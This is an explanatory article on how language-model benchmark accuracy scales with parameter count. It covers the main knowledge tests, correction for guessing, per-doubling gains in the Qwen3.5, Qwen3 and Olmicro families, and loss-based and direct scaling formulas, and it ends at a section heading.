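# How benchmark accuracy scales with parameter count in language models, and where the scaling breaks down

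## Model size, knowledge benchmarks and what a score means

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Its size is usually given as its parameter count, N, the number of numerical weights it learns in training. Published models range from a few hundred million (M) parameters through billions (B) to more than a trillion (T). Since about 2020, developers have compared models on broad exams with questions from dozens of school, university and professional subjects, and larger models have generally scored higher. How much higher depends on where the models fall in the size range, the kind of question and the year they were trained. It also depends on what the score measures, since 40% on one test can reflect much less knowledge than 40% on another.

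### What the size of a model refers to

Developers begin by training a model on a very large body of text, which they cut into tokens (words or fragments of words). At each token the model makes a prediction, and the training procedure shifts the weights slightly to make the right token more likely next time. The number of training tokens, D, matters alongside N, and the two together determine the training compute C, the number of arithmetic operations that training takes:

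C ≈ 6 × N × D

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes about two, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to correct the weights takes about four more. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) trained models of up to 17B parameters on up to 350B tokens. By the formula, a run at both limits would take about 3.6 × 10²² operations.

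Its token-to-parameter ratio, D divided by N, is about 20, close to the best ratio for a fixed compute budget under the 2022 "Chinchilla" scaling laws. Krajewski and colleagues also trained models at ratios as high as 160, and developers who want a small model that is cheap to run often use much higher ratios. Two models with the same parameter count can therefore have very different training compute, with one using many times more than the other.

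For some models even N is ambiguous. A dense model uses all its parameters for every token. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks, so it has a total parameter count and a smaller active one. Alibaba's Qwen team puts both counts in its model names. Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B has 80B parameters in total and about 3B active, so its apparent size varies by a factor of more than 25 depending on which count is used. The compute formula should use the active count, but all 80B parameters have to fit in memory and are available for storing what the model has learned.

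The first stage of training produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant, using example instructions, worked answers and rewards for good responses. This changes the values of the weights but not their number, and it can change a score substantially. In *SuperGPQA* (2025), a test of graduate-level knowledge from the research collective M-A-P and ByteDance, the base version of DeepSeek-V3 scored 32.14% and the post-trained version 47.40%. Qwen2.5-72B scored 34.33% before post-training and 40.75% after. DeepSeek-V3 therefore ranked below Qwen2.5-72B before post-training and above it afterward, so the ranking of two models can depend on which versions an evaluator picks.

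Many recent models also have a thinking mode, in which they write out their reasoning before answering. Qwen3.5-4B, a post-trained model with 4B parameters, does this by default, but users can turn it off. The same weights therefore have two scores on every test, and the score with thinking is usually higher on questions that take several steps.

All this assumes that the parameter count is public. It is for open-weight models, which anyone can download. Proprietary models run only as a service, and their developers usually keep the size secret. In August 2026 the programmer Simon Willison (2026) compared four models that scored within a point of each other on one composite index. Three were open-weight, with 27B, 753B and 1.7T parameters. The fourth was OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, which Willison could only presume was well above 27B. Any fitted relation between size and accuracy therefore rests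 on open-weight models and the few proprietary ones whose developers have published a parameter count.

### The main tests

MMLU is the oldest of the tests still in wide use. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) described it in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, and assembled it from freely available material such as practice questions for the US medical licensing examination. Its subjects range from elementary mathematics to professional law. Crowd workers without special training scored 34.5%, and the paper estimates, partly by educated guess, that experts would score about 89.8%.

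Two later tests derive from MMLU. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema, Ong and colleagues, 2024) introduced MMLU-Redux, for which experts rechecked 100 questions from each MMLU subject. From these, the paper estimated that 6.49% of all MMLU questions contain errors. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) designed *MMLU-Pro* to be harder. They merged the subjects into 14, added problems that require calculation, and used GPT-4-Turbo to write extra wrong answers until most questions had ten options. They also ran eight small models, with roughly 6B to 13B parameters, and removed the 5,886 questions that more than four of them answered correctly. This removed many questions that small models of that period could answer, which widens the gap between their scores and those of larger models.

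SuperGPQA covers a much wider range of fields, including agriculture and light industry, though science, engineering and medicine supply 77.2% of its questions. GPQA is narrower, with a few hundred questions in biology, physics and chemistry that specialists wrote so that a web search would not answer them. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), experts scored 65% on the main set of 448 questions, while skilled non-experts scored 34% despite spending an average of more than half an hour online. Developers mostly report results on the Diamond subset, which keeps the questions that both expert checkers got right and most non-experts got wrong. *USA* (2026), a paper on training language agents, gives the same two figures as human baselines for Diamond. That looks doubtful, because selecting questions this way should raise the expert score and lower the non-expert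 score.

C-Eval covers Chinese examinations from middle school to professional level. To reduce the risk that the questions were already in models' training data, Huang, Bai and colleagues (*C-EVAL*, 2023) drew mainly on mock exams, many of them in PDF or Word files, and kept the test set answers private.

The last two tests are not multiple choice. SimpleQA, built at OpenAI, asks for facts with a single short answer, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024, *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*). It includes a question only if at least one of four responses from OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, was wrong. AA-Omniscience comes from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. An automated agent wrote its questions from authoritative sources in business, law, health, software and other fields (Jackson, Keating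 and colleagues, 2025, *AA-Omniscience*). The model has no search tool or documents to consult. Both tests measure factual recall, since a model can answer the questions only from memory.

| Test | Questions | Subjects | Answer options | Chance level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 15,908 (14,079 in the test set) | 57 | 4 | 25% |
| MMLU-Redux | 5,700 | 57 | 4 | 25% |
| MMLU-Pro | 12,032 | 14 | up to 10, average 9.47 | about 10% |
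| SuperGPQA | 26,529 | 285 subfields in 13 disciplines | average 9.67 | about 10% |
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | 3 | 4 | 25% |
| C-Eval | 13,948 | 52 | 4 | 25% |
| SimpleQA | 4,326 | general knowledge, no fixed list | none, short answer | near 0 |
| AA-Omniscience | 6,000 (3,000 in version 1.1) | 42 topics in 6 domains | none, short answer | near 0 |

### Correcting for guesses

On a four-option test a model that knows nothing still scores about 25%. The usual correction rescales accuracy so that pure guessing scores 0 and a perfect paper scores 1. In the form that Krajewski and colleagues use, with Q for raw accuracy and Qrandom for the chance level:

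Q′ = (Q − Qrandom) / (1 − Qrandom)

The formula assumes that a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses blindly at the rest. Its raw accuracy is then k + (1 − k) × Qrandom, and solving for k gives Q′. A raw score of 40% therefore corrects to (40 − 25) / 75, or 20%, on MMLU and to (40 − 10) / 90, or 33%, on MMLU-Pro. The assumption is too simple, because a model that rules out two of four options and then picks at random gets credit for partial knowledge. Even so, Q′ is a much better basis than raw accuracy for comparing tests with different numbers of options.

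Qwen reports that Qwen3.5-4B scores 79.1% on MMLU-Pro and 76.2% on GPQA Diamond, which makes the two tests look about equally hard for it. Correcting for guessing lowers the scores to 76.8% and 68.3% and widens the gap from about 3 points to more than 8.

The number of options can vary within a test. In MMLU-Pro, 83% of the questions have ten options and the rest have fewer, so the true chance level is nearer 11% than 10%. This barely changes the worked example, but *MuseBench* (2026), a benchmark on the audiovisual arts, shows the cleaner method, which is to apply the same formula to each question with its own chance level and then average the results. Krajewski and colleagues estimate the chance level, rather than assuming it, by training ten tiny models and averaging their scores.

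Some evidence suggests that adjusting for chance makes the effect of model size clearer. *Scaling Language Models* (2021), DeepMind's report on its Gopher models, subtracted the chance level question by question on 62 multiple-choice tasks. The adjusted scores correlated better with the logarithm of model size than the raw scores did, although the broad pattern of results stayed the same.

### Scoring answers from memory

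Blind guessing rarely earns points on short-answer tests, but graders must decide how to score "I don't know". SimpleQA grades each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. In the results of Wei and colleagues, GPT-4o answered 38.2% of all questions correctly and declined 1%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 28.9% correctly and declined 35%. Among the questions each model attempted, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better, with 44.5% correct compared with 38.0% for GPT-4o. Wei and colleagues suggested a single score that gives one point for a correct answer, nothing for declining and a fixed penalty for a wrong answer.

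AA-Omniscience adopts this idea with a penalty of one point. Its instructions tell the model to answer only if it is confident, and a second model grades the responses. With c correct, p partially correct, i incorrect and a abstentions, Jackson and colleagues define three measures:

Accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)

Hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

Omniscience Index = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

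The hallucination rate is the share of a model's failures that are wrong answers rather than abstentions or partly correct answers. The denominator excludes correct answers, so a rate of 80% does not mean that 80% of the model's answers are false. The index runs from −100 to 100, and a model scores 0 when it gives as many wrong answers as right ones. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current version, calls the index the net score.

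Two models that each know 35 answers out of 100 can get different scores. If one abstains from the other 65 questions, it has an accuracy of 35%, a hallucination rate of 0 and an index of 35. If the other guesses at all 65 and gets 5 right by chance, its accuracy is 40%, but its 60 wrong answers give it a hallucination rate of 100% and an index of −20. A guess raises expected accuracy if it has any chance of being right, but raises the expected index only if it is more likely right than wrong.

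Real models differ in this way. In the original results, GPT-5 had 39% accuracy and a hallucination rate of 81%, which gives an index of about −10. Claude 4.1 Opus had 36% accuracy and the highest index of the 36 models tested, 4.8. On version 1.1, Artificial Analysis lists Claude Fable 5.1 with the highest accuracy, 68%, and a net score of 46. Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score, 54, and a hallucination rate of only 11%. By the formulas, its accuracy must be about 59%, lower than Fable's. One weakness of the index is that a model that declined every question would score 0, which would have placed it fourth in the original test.

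Accuracy measures how knowledge relates to model size more directly than the index does. The index also reflects how readily a model abstains, which developers can change in post-training without adding parameters.

### Comparing scores from different developers

A score reported as "MMLU: 70%" depends on several choices it doesn't show, such as whether the prompt includes solved examples. The largest GPT-3 model, with 175B parameters, scored 43.9% on MMLU when Hendrycks and colleagues put up to five examples before each question and about 37.7% when they gave none. After correction for chance, those scores become 25% and 17%. Scores also depend on the prompt's wording, varying by 4–5% on MMLU and about 2% on MMLU-Pro across the 24 prompt styles that Wang and colleagues tried.

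Evaluators also extract answers in different ways. The original MMLU procedure compares the probabilities that the model assigns to the letters A, B, C and D as the next token, and takes the highest. The MMLU-Pro procedure lets the model reason in writing, then searches the text for a phrase such as "answer is". If the search fails, the program picks an option at random, so a model that reasons well but formats its answers badly scores at chance on those questions. Wang and colleagues found that written reasoning raised GPT-4o's result on MMLU-Pro by 19% but tended to lower results on the original MMLU.

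Test conditions can differ even within a single table. In Wang and colleagues' table, two Gemini models were given no examples and all the others were given five. On a mathematics test with images, Qwen used one fixed prompt for its own model and reported the better of two runs for its competitors, which if anything favours the competitors. Independent evaluators remove part of the problem. Artificial Analysis gives every model the same kind of instructions without examples. It sets the temperature, which controls randomness, to 0 for models that do not reason in writing and 0.6 for those that do, unless the developer recommends another value. But evaluators also change their tests. Version 1.1 of AA-Omniscience dropped questions that had become too easy, so most models score lower on it than on the first version, though the models are no worse.

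Scores also vary by chance with the choice of questions, and they vary more on shorter tests. For a model with a true accuracy of 75%, the standard error is about 0.4 points on the 14,079 test questions of MMLU and about 3 points on the 198 of GPQA Diamond. Qwen reports 81.7% on Diamond for its 9B model and 76.2% for its 4B model, a difference of about eleven questions.

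## How scores rise with size inside one model family

Comparisons between unrelated models mix the effect of size with differences in training data, post-training and test conditions. To reduce this problem, researchers usually compare models within one family, a set of models of different sizes that one developer trained at about the same time and in a similar way. Within a family, scores on broad knowledge tests almost always rise with size, but more slowly among the largest models than among the smallest.

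### The Qwen3.5 models

Alibaba's Qwen3.5 family covers an unusually wide range of sizes, with eight open-weight models from 0.8B to 397B parameters. Qwen released the largest on February 16, 2026, and the 27B, 35B and 122B models eight days later. Five of the eight models are dense and three are mixtures of experts. The table gives the percentage of correct answers in thinking mode.

| Model | Type | MMLU-Pro | MMLU-Redux | SuperGPQA | GPQA Diamond |
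|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8B | dense | 42.3 | 59.5 | 21.3 | 11.9 |
| 2B | dense | 66.5 | 79.6 | 37.5 | 51.6 |
| 4B | dense | 79.1 | 88.8 | 52.9 | 76.2 |
| 9B | dense | 82.5 | 91.1 | 58.2 | 81.7 |
| 27B | dense | 86.1 | 93.2 | 65.6 | 85.5 |
| 35B-A3B | mixture of experts | 85.3 | 93.3 | 63.4 | 84.2 |
| 122B-A10B | mixture of experts | 86.7 | 94.0 | 67.1 | 86.6 |
| 397B-A17B | mixture of experts | 87.8 | 94.9 | 70.4 | 88.4 |

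These scores come from four model cards, the pages on which developers describe their models. Qwen's card for the 4B model lists the 4B and 9B scores, its card for the 27B model lists those of the three medium-sized models, and its card for the largest model lists that model's scores. Alibaba Cloud published the same figures for the largest model on the first three tests. The 0.8B and 2B scores come from a copy of Qwen's card that the user noizu posted as *Qwen3.5-0.8B*.

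The Qwen3.5 model cards may not all report scores in the same way. Qwen labels scores as thinking mode only on the card for the smallest models, although models from 4B upward think by default. It also writes "GPQA" for the 0.8B, 2B and 397B models and "GPQA Diamond" for the others, but probably means the Diamond subset in both cases. GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model that Qwen included for comparison, has identical scores on the 4B and 27B cards, which suggests that the cards are comparable.

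### What each doubling adds

The sizes are unevenly spaced, so the raw differences between rows are hard to compare. Dividing each difference by the number of doublings in parameter count puts them on one scale. For two models with parameter counts N₁ and N₂ and scores S₁ and S₂:

Gain per doubling = (S₂ − S₁) / log₂(N₂ / N₁)

From 0.8B to 2B, the parameter count grows 2.5-fold, which is 1.32 doublings. The MMLU-Pro score rises by 24.2 points, so the gain is 24.2 / 1.32, or 18.3 points per doubling. The same calculation for the other steps gives:

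| Step | Doublings | MMLU-Pro | MMLU-Redux | SuperGPQA | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8B to 2B | 1.32 | 18.3 | 15.2 | 12.3 | 30.0 |
| 2B to 4B | 1.00 | 12.6 | 9.2 | 15.4 | 24.6 |
| 4B to 9B | 1.17 | 2.9 | 2.0 | 4.5 | 4.7 |
| 9B to 27B | 1.58 | 2.3 | 1.3 | 4.7 | 2.4 |
| 27B to 397B | 3.88 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.7 |

On MMLU-Pro, the gain falls from 18 points per doubling to 13, then to 3, and averages 1 point per doubling from 9B to 397B. A log-linear relation, in which every doubling adds the same number of points, does not fit the whole family. If the first step's rate had continued, the 9B model would have scored 106%.

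The first figures are approximate because the model names round their parameter counts. If the smallest model had 0.85B parameters, the gain on the first step would be 19.6 points rather than 18.3, which is too small a change to affect the overall shape.

Correcting for guessing does not remove the bend either, because it multiplies every gain on a test by the same factor, about 1.11 with ten answer options and 1.33 with four. It does change how tests compare with each other. MMLU-Redux seems to rise more slowly than MMLU-Pro between 0.8B and 2B, but after correction both gain about 20 points per doubling.

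The flattening starts later on SuperGPQA, the hardest of the three large tests for these models. The biggest gain on SuperGPQA comes between 2B and 4B, where gains on MMLU-Pro are already shrinking. From 9B to 27B, SuperGPQA scores still rise by 4.7 points per doubling, twice as much as MMLU-Pro scores. By 4B, the family has made 81% of its total rise on MMLU-Pro but 64% of its rise on SuperGPQA. Replacing the 4B model with the 397B one, which has about 100 times as many parameters, adds 8.7 points on MMLU-Pro and 17.5 on SuperGPQA.

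Some of this difference arises because the tests leave different amounts of room for improvement. Between 4B and 397B parameters, the share of wrong answers falls by 42% on MMLU-Pro and 37% on SuperGPQA, so extra size removes a similar proportion of errors on both tests.

Small models can trail large ones by more on multilingual tests than on English ones. MMLU-ProX is a version of MMLU-Pro in many languages, and Qwen reports the average over 29 of them. The 4B model scores 71.5% and the 397B model 84.7%, a gap of 13.2 points, compared with 8.7 on the English MMLU-Pro. The 2B model has the largest drop between the two tests, from 66.5% on MMLU-Pro to 52.3% on MMLU-ProX.

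The steep part of the curve can be much steeper on a mathematics test than on any knowledge test. On the February 2025 problems of HMMT, a mathematics competition for secondary school students, the 2B model scored 22.9% and the 4B model 74.0%. This 51-point gain from doubling the parameter count is four times the gain on MMLU-Pro over the same step.

GPQA Diamond has too few questions to rank the largest models. The 27B, 35B and 122B models score within 2.4 points of one another, about one standard error. SuperGPQA has a standard error of only about 0.3 points, so it is much better for comparing large models.

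### The smallest models with and without thinking

Qwen published scores for the 0.8B and 2B models with and without written reasoning. Comparing the two sets shows whether the steep rise in scores among the smallest models depends on that reasoning.

| Test | 0.8B, no thinking | 0.8B, thinking | 2B, no thinking | 2B, thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 29.7 | 42.3 | 55.3 | 66.5 |
| MMLU-Redux | 48.5 | 59.5 | 69.2 | 79.6 |
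| SuperGPQA | 16.9 | 21.3 | 30.4 | 37.5 |

Thinking raises both models' MMLU-Pro scores by 11 to 13 points but leaves the slope almost unchanged. Scores rise by 18.3 points per doubling of parameters with thinking and 19.4 without. At this size, extra parameters also raise scores more than thinking does. The 2B model without thinking beats the 0.8B model with thinking on all three tests, including by 13 points on MMLU-Pro.

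The 0.8B model scored 11.9% on GPQA, while random guessing would give about 25%. On 198 questions, that gap is more than four standard errors, so bad luck is very unlikely to explain it. According to the model card that noizu copied, the 0.8B model is more prone than the larger models in its family to "thinking loops", in which it keeps reasoning and may never finish. It gets no credit for questions it never answers, so these loops could push its score below that of random guessing.

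Results on IFEval, which measures whether a model follows instructions such as a word limit, also support this explanation. Thinking lowers the 0.8B model's score from 52.1 to 44.0 but raises the 2B model's from 61.2 to 78.6. The gain of 30 points per doubling on GPQA is therefore misleading. It would have been about 20 points per doubling if the 0.8B model had guessed at random on every question.

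### Two other families

The same bend appears in Qwen3, the 2025 generation. Qwen included several Qwen3 models and two open-weight OpenAI models on the Qwen3.5 model cards for comparison. These, too, are Qwen's reported scores with reasoning.

| Model | MMLU-Pro | MMLU-Redux | SuperGPQA | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 56.5 | 73.9 | 31.2 | 40.1 |
| Qwen3-4B-2507 | 74.0 | 86.1 | 47.8 | 65.8 |
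| Qwen3-30B-A3B-2507 | 80.9 | 91.4 | 56.8 | 73.4 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 84.4 | 93.8 | 64.9 | 81.1 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 74.8 | 87.8 | 48.5 | 71.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 80.8 | 91.0 | 54.6 | 80.1 |

For Qwen3, the gain on MMLU-Pro falls from 14.2 points per doubling of parameters between 1.7B and 4B to 2.4 between 4B and 30B, and then to 1.2 between 30B and 235B. On SuperGPQA, the three figures are 13.4, 3.1 and 2.7. After 4B, SuperGPQA scores keep rising at nearly the same rate per doubling, while the MMLU-Pro gain halves after 30B. The first gain is probably overstated on both tests because the 1.7B model is the original release, while the 4B model is an updated version from July 2025, marked by "2507" in its name.

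OpenAI's two GPT-OSS models differ in size by a factor of six, or 2.6 doublings. Between them, scores rise by 2.3 points per doubling on MMLU-Pro and 2.4 on SuperGPQA. Qwen3.5 gains only 0.3 points per doubling on MMLU-Pro over roughly the same size range, from 27B to 122B, but it starts from a higher score. Between 4B and 27B, where it climbs from 79.1% to 86.1%, it gains 2.5 points per doubling, close to the GPT-OSS rate. This suggests that where a family flattens depends more on the score it has reached than on its parameter count. The evidence is weak, because two GPT-OSS models are too few to show a curve and a competitor ran the tests.

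### Olmicro, a family built for comparison

In November 2026, the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a US research institute, released a model family that comes much closer to an experiment on size than Qwen3.5, which Alibaba did not design as one. *Introducing Olmicro* presents five base models with 275M to 2.7B parameters, whereas all the models so far have been through post-training. The five share one architecture and one training recipe, and Ai2 has published the training data, the code and 1,707 intermediate checkpoints, which are copies of the models saved during training.

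Training has three stages, and only the first, pretraining, uses a number of tokens that depends on model size. *Olmicro* (Park, 2026), a Korean summary of the technical report, gives the rule as 2,000 tokens for each parameter outside the embedding table, which stores a list of numbers for every token in the model's vocabulary. All five models then train on 100B tokens of selected data and another 100B tokens that prepare them for long inputs. The compute figures in the table below come from the formula C ≈ 6 × N × D.

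| Model | Pretraining tokens | Total tokens | Total tokens per parameter | Training compute (operations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 275M | 423B | 623B | 2,265 | 1.0 × 10²¹ |
| 450M | 754B | 954B | 2,120 | 2.6 × 10²¹ |
| 810M | 1.42T | 1.62T | 2,000 | 7.9 × 10²¹ |
| 1.4B | 2.59T | 2.79T | 1,993 | 2.3 × 10²² |
| 2.7B | 5.07T | 5.27T | 1,952 | 8.5 × 10²² |

Ai2 tested the models on OlmoBaseEval, which averages the results of five groups of tasks: multiple-choice questions on science and mathematics, multiple-choice questions on other subjects, questions with written answers, mathematics problems, and programming. The average rises from 27.4 for the smallest model to 56.5 for the largest, or about 8.8 points per doubling in size.

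Ai2 fitted a log-linear relation to the four smaller models and extended it to 2.7B, where the prediction was within 0.3 points of the actual score. That error is small, since going from 1.4B to 2.7B would add a little over 8 points at the family's average rate. The test was fairly easy, though, because that step is slightly less than one doubling. The result is good evidence that a developer can use small models to predict the score of one about twice as large, but almost no evidence about a model 100 times as large.

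At 8.8 points per doubling, the score would reach 100 at about 80B parameters, so the line has to flatten before that. Ai2 could not train much larger models with this recipe. According to Park, the pretraining data amounts to about 6T tokens, which at 2,000 tokens per parameter limits the models to about 3B.

Olmicro and Qwen3.5 look different partly because they cover different parts of the score range. All the Olmicro averages lie between 27 and 57, while Qwen3.5 flattens on MMLU-Pro only above about 79%. Averaging may also straighten the Olmicro line. Scores on mathematics, programming and factual questions probably rise fastest at different model sizes, so their average rises more smoothly than any one of them.

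### What else changes with size

Even in a family as consistent as Olmicro, training data grows along with parameter count. The largest model has 9.8 times the parameters of the smallest and was trained on 8.5 times as many tokens, so its training took about 83 times the compute. The gain of 8.8 points per doubling of parameters therefore reflects both increases. Per doubling of compute, the gain is about 4.6 points.

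Pythia, a family that the research group EleutherAI released in 2023, instead gave every size the same number of tokens. The smallest models therefore got far more tokens per parameter than the largest, which favours the small models and makes the curve flatter. Keeping the ratio of tokens to parameters equal makes the curve steeper, because the large models then get more data.

One comparison suggests that extra tokens matter less than extra parameters at such high ratios of tokens to parameters. SmolLM3, a 3B model from another developer, trained on 11.2T tokens, more than twice as many as Olmicro 2.7B. Ai2 measured average scores of 56.7 for SmolLM3 and 56.5 for Olmicro. But the models also differed in data and training recipe, so better data in Olmicro could hide a benefit from SmolLM3's additional tokens.

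The intermediate checkpoints allow a more direct test at the same token count, comparing the 2.7B model after 423B tokens of pretraining with the 275M model at the end of its own pretraining. This would still be slightly unfair to the larger model. Ai2 lowers the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment to the weights, to zero by the end of each stage. This usually improves a model, and a mid-stage checkpoint has not had the full benefit.

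Distillation, or training a small model on the outputs of a larger one, makes the scaling curve look flatter than it should. A 1B model trained on the outputs of a model many times its size scores higher than it would with ordinary training text alone, which narrows the gap to the large models. Park reports that the Olmicro team gave distillation as a reason for building a new family, because Google's small Gemma 3 models and Meta's small Llama 3.2 models were distilled from larger models.

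Nobody outside Alibaba can tell how much this affects Qwen3.5. The DeepLearning.AI article *Qwen3.5 Outperforms Bigger Models, Leads Vision Benchmarks* notes that the company has not disclosed the training data or methods, so the token count for each size and any use of distillation are unknown. Post-training appears to have differed between sizes, since the 0.8B model answers without thinking by default and the 4B model thinks by default. The 51-point jump on HMMT between 2B and 4B also seems too large for size alone, though it could be the steep part of the curve on a test that needs many correct steps in a row.

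The upper half of the table is harder to interpret because the family changes from dense models to mixtures of experts. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B has more total parameters than the dense 27B model but scores lower on three of the four tests and only 0.1 points higher on the fourth. The 122B model beats the 27B model on all four by 0.6 to 1.5 points, with 4.5 times as many total parameters but less than half as many active ones. Across the whole family, scores don't consistently rise with either total or active parameters. The 397B model uses only 17B parameters per token, and a dense model of the same total size would probably score higher, so the gains above 27B may understate the effect of size.

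The flattening does not depend on this change. Among the five dense models, the gain on MMLU-Pro already falls from 18.3 to 2.3 points per doubling of parameters by 27B. The three mixture-of-experts models also improve slowly when compared only with each other. From 35B to 397B, they gain 0.7 points on MMLU-Pro and 2.0 on SuperGPQA per doubling of total parameters, or 1.0 and 2.8 per doubling of active parameters.

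The embedding table makes the parameter counts of even the small dense models less comparable than they look. Qwen3.5 uses the same vocabulary of 248,320 entries at every size. In the 0.8B model each entry has 1,024 numbers, so the table takes up about 0.25B parameters, nearly a third of the model. In the 4B model it takes up about 0.64B, or 16%. Between these two models, the parameters outside the table grow about 6.2-fold, while the total grows 5-fold. Counting only the parameters outside the table lowers the average gain on MMLU-Pro from 15.8 to 14.0 points per doubling, so a small part of the steep rise among the smallest models comes from including the table in the count.

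## Formulas that link size to accuracy

Scores in the Qwen families do not rise along a straight line, so predicting the score of a larger model takes a formula that bends. Researchers already had one for training loss, which measures how little probability a model gives to the token that actually comes next. In the form that the Chinchilla scaling laws made standard, with N parameters and D training tokens:

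L(N, D) = A / N^α + B / D^β + E

The constants A, B, α, β and E come from fitting the formula to trained models. The first term is the loss due to limited size, and the second is the loss due to limited data. Both are power laws, so each doubling of N divides the first term by the same factor, 2^α, however large the model is. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited size and data, because no model can predict text perfectly.

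Accuracy behaves differently because it has a floor at the chance level and a ceiling at 100%. Plotted against the logarithm of size or compute, it tends to follow an S-shaped curve that is flat near chance, steep in the middle and flat again near the top. To model this curve, researchers either predict loss and convert it to accuracy, or fit a curve to accuracy directly.

### Predicting accuracy through loss

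Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, predicted the scores of two large models from a "ladder" of 16 small ones. The ladder has four sizes, from 190M to 1.3B parameters, each trained at about 20, 40, 100 and 200 tokens per parameter. The targets were two of Ai2's OLMo 2 models, a 7B model trained on about 4T tokens and a 13B model trained on 5T. The small models had the same architecture and data mixture as the targets.

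The first stage predicts task loss, the loss on the correct answer to each test question divided by the length of that answer in bytes. Bhagia and colleagues fitted the formula above to the task losses of the 16 models, separately for each test. Entering a target model's N and D into the fitted formula gives its predicted task loss.

The second stage converts task loss into accuracy with a sigmoid, a standard S-shaped curve:

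Accuracy = a / (1 + e^(−k(L − L₀))) + b

Here L₀ is the loss at the middle of the curve, k sets its steepness, and a and b set its upper and lower limits. This stage can use many more data points, because intermediate checkpoints of all the ladder models fall on roughly the same curve. The fit used about 1,400 pairs of loss and accuracy, plus an artificial point with zero loss and 100% accuracy.

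For MMLU, the fitted formulas are:

L = 38.07 / N^0.23 + 100.09 / D^0.24 + 0.45

Accuracy = 1 − 0.74 / (1 + e^(−4.83(L − 0.62)))

For the 13B model, the size term is 0.18 and the data term is 0.09, so the predicted loss is 0.72 and the predicted accuracy is about 54%. That is almost 3 points too high, because the published constants are rounded. N is so large that changing its exponent by 0.005 changes the size term by about 12%. With the unrounded constants, the prediction was within 0.3 points of the actual score.

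The table gives the absolute errors for all eight tests, in percentage points.

| Test | 7B model | 13B model |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| HellaSwag (how a scene continues) | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| Social IQa (social situations) | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| CommonsenseQA | 3.1 | 3.5 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 5.2 | 3.7 |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 8.0 | 10.0 |
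| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | 10.4 | 11.1 |

The MMLU result is impressive given how far the method extrapolated. The 13B model has about ten times as many parameters as the largest ladder model and took about 200 times as much compute to train. The whole ladder took 5.2 × 10²¹ operations, or 1.3% of the compute for the 13B model. With a much smaller ladder, which used only 0.1% of the 7B model's compute, the relative error on MMLU rose from 1.3% to about 12%.

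On the two ARC tests, most of the prediction error came from the first stage, which predicted too high a loss. Replacing task loss with the loss on ordinary web text cut the ARC-Challenge error for the 7B model from 10.4 points to 0.9. But the same change raised the MMLU error for the 13B model from 0.3 to 2.6, so neither kind of loss is best for every test. Tests where a small model's task loss fluctuated more near the end of training tended to have larger prediction errors, so developers can get some warning by checking these fluctuations.

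Bhagia and colleagues also measured MMLU accuracy by ranked classification, which differs from the format developers usually use for published scores. In ranked classification, the model never sees the list of options. The evaluator computes the loss on the text of each option separately and counts the option with the lowest loss as the answer. In the usual format, the model sees all the options and picks a letter. Small models score near chance in this format until they suddenly improve, so the ladder models give no useful data for the second stage. Bhagia and colleagues got errors of 0.3 and 0.4 points in the usual format, but only by using checkpoints of the target models themselves, from up to halfway through training for the 7B model and up to a quarter of the way through for the 13B model. Because it needs these checkpoints, this method could only help a developer decide whether to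 finish a training run that has already started.

### Predicting accuracy directly

Krajewski and colleagues, a team at Apple, skipped the loss stage in December 2025. For models with the same token-to-parameter ratio, they proposed a law with only two constants, A and α:

−log Q = A / C^α

C is training compute and Q is accuracy, corrected for chance on multiple-choice tests. The logarithm of Q is negative because Q is less than 1, so the minus sign makes the left side positive. As compute grows, the left side shrinks towards 0 and Q approaches 1 (100%).

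This simple formula produces an S-shaped curve. If each tenfold increase in compute halves −log Q, which is the same as taking the square root of Q, then five such increases raise Q from 5% to 22%, 47%, 69%, 83% and 91%, with gains of 17, 25, 22, 14 and 8 points. Under this formula, accuracy always rises fastest with the logarithm of compute when Q is about 37%, which is a raw score of 53% on a test with four options. A plain power law for accuracy would flatten from the start, and Krajewski and colleagues rejected it because their measured curves on ARC-Easy and HellaSwag became steeper at first.

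Their 130 training runs covered 48 compute budgets and five token-to-parameter ratios, with up to 17B parameters and 350B tokens. The training data was 75% web text, 15% code and 10% mathematics. The 12 benchmarks tested science questions, common sense, factual recall, mathematics and programming, and did not include MMLU.

To test the law, Krajewski and colleagues fitted it to runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ operations and predicted the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The average error was 2.0 points, ranging from 0.5 on SciQ, a set of science questions, to 5.6 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. On TriviaQA, which tests factual recall, the error was 2.6 points. A more flexible formula with six constants had an average error of 2.5 points. Each formula did better on six of the 12 tests, so the simpler one's main advantage is needing fewer constants.

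For models with different token-to-parameter ratios, the law has separate terms for size and data:

−log Q = A / N^α + B / D^β

Krajewski and colleagues fitted this version without the largest runs or any runs at 160 tokens per parameter, the highest ratio in the experiment. The average error was 1.8 points on the held-out runs and 0.9 on the runs used for fitting.

The simpler law follows from this one if the two exponents are equal. At 20 tokens per parameter, D is 20N and the compute C is 6 × N × 20N, or 120N². Both terms are then proportional to N^(−α), and therefore to C^(−α/2). If the exponents differ, a single power law is only an approximation.

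### Why adding parameters alone stops helping

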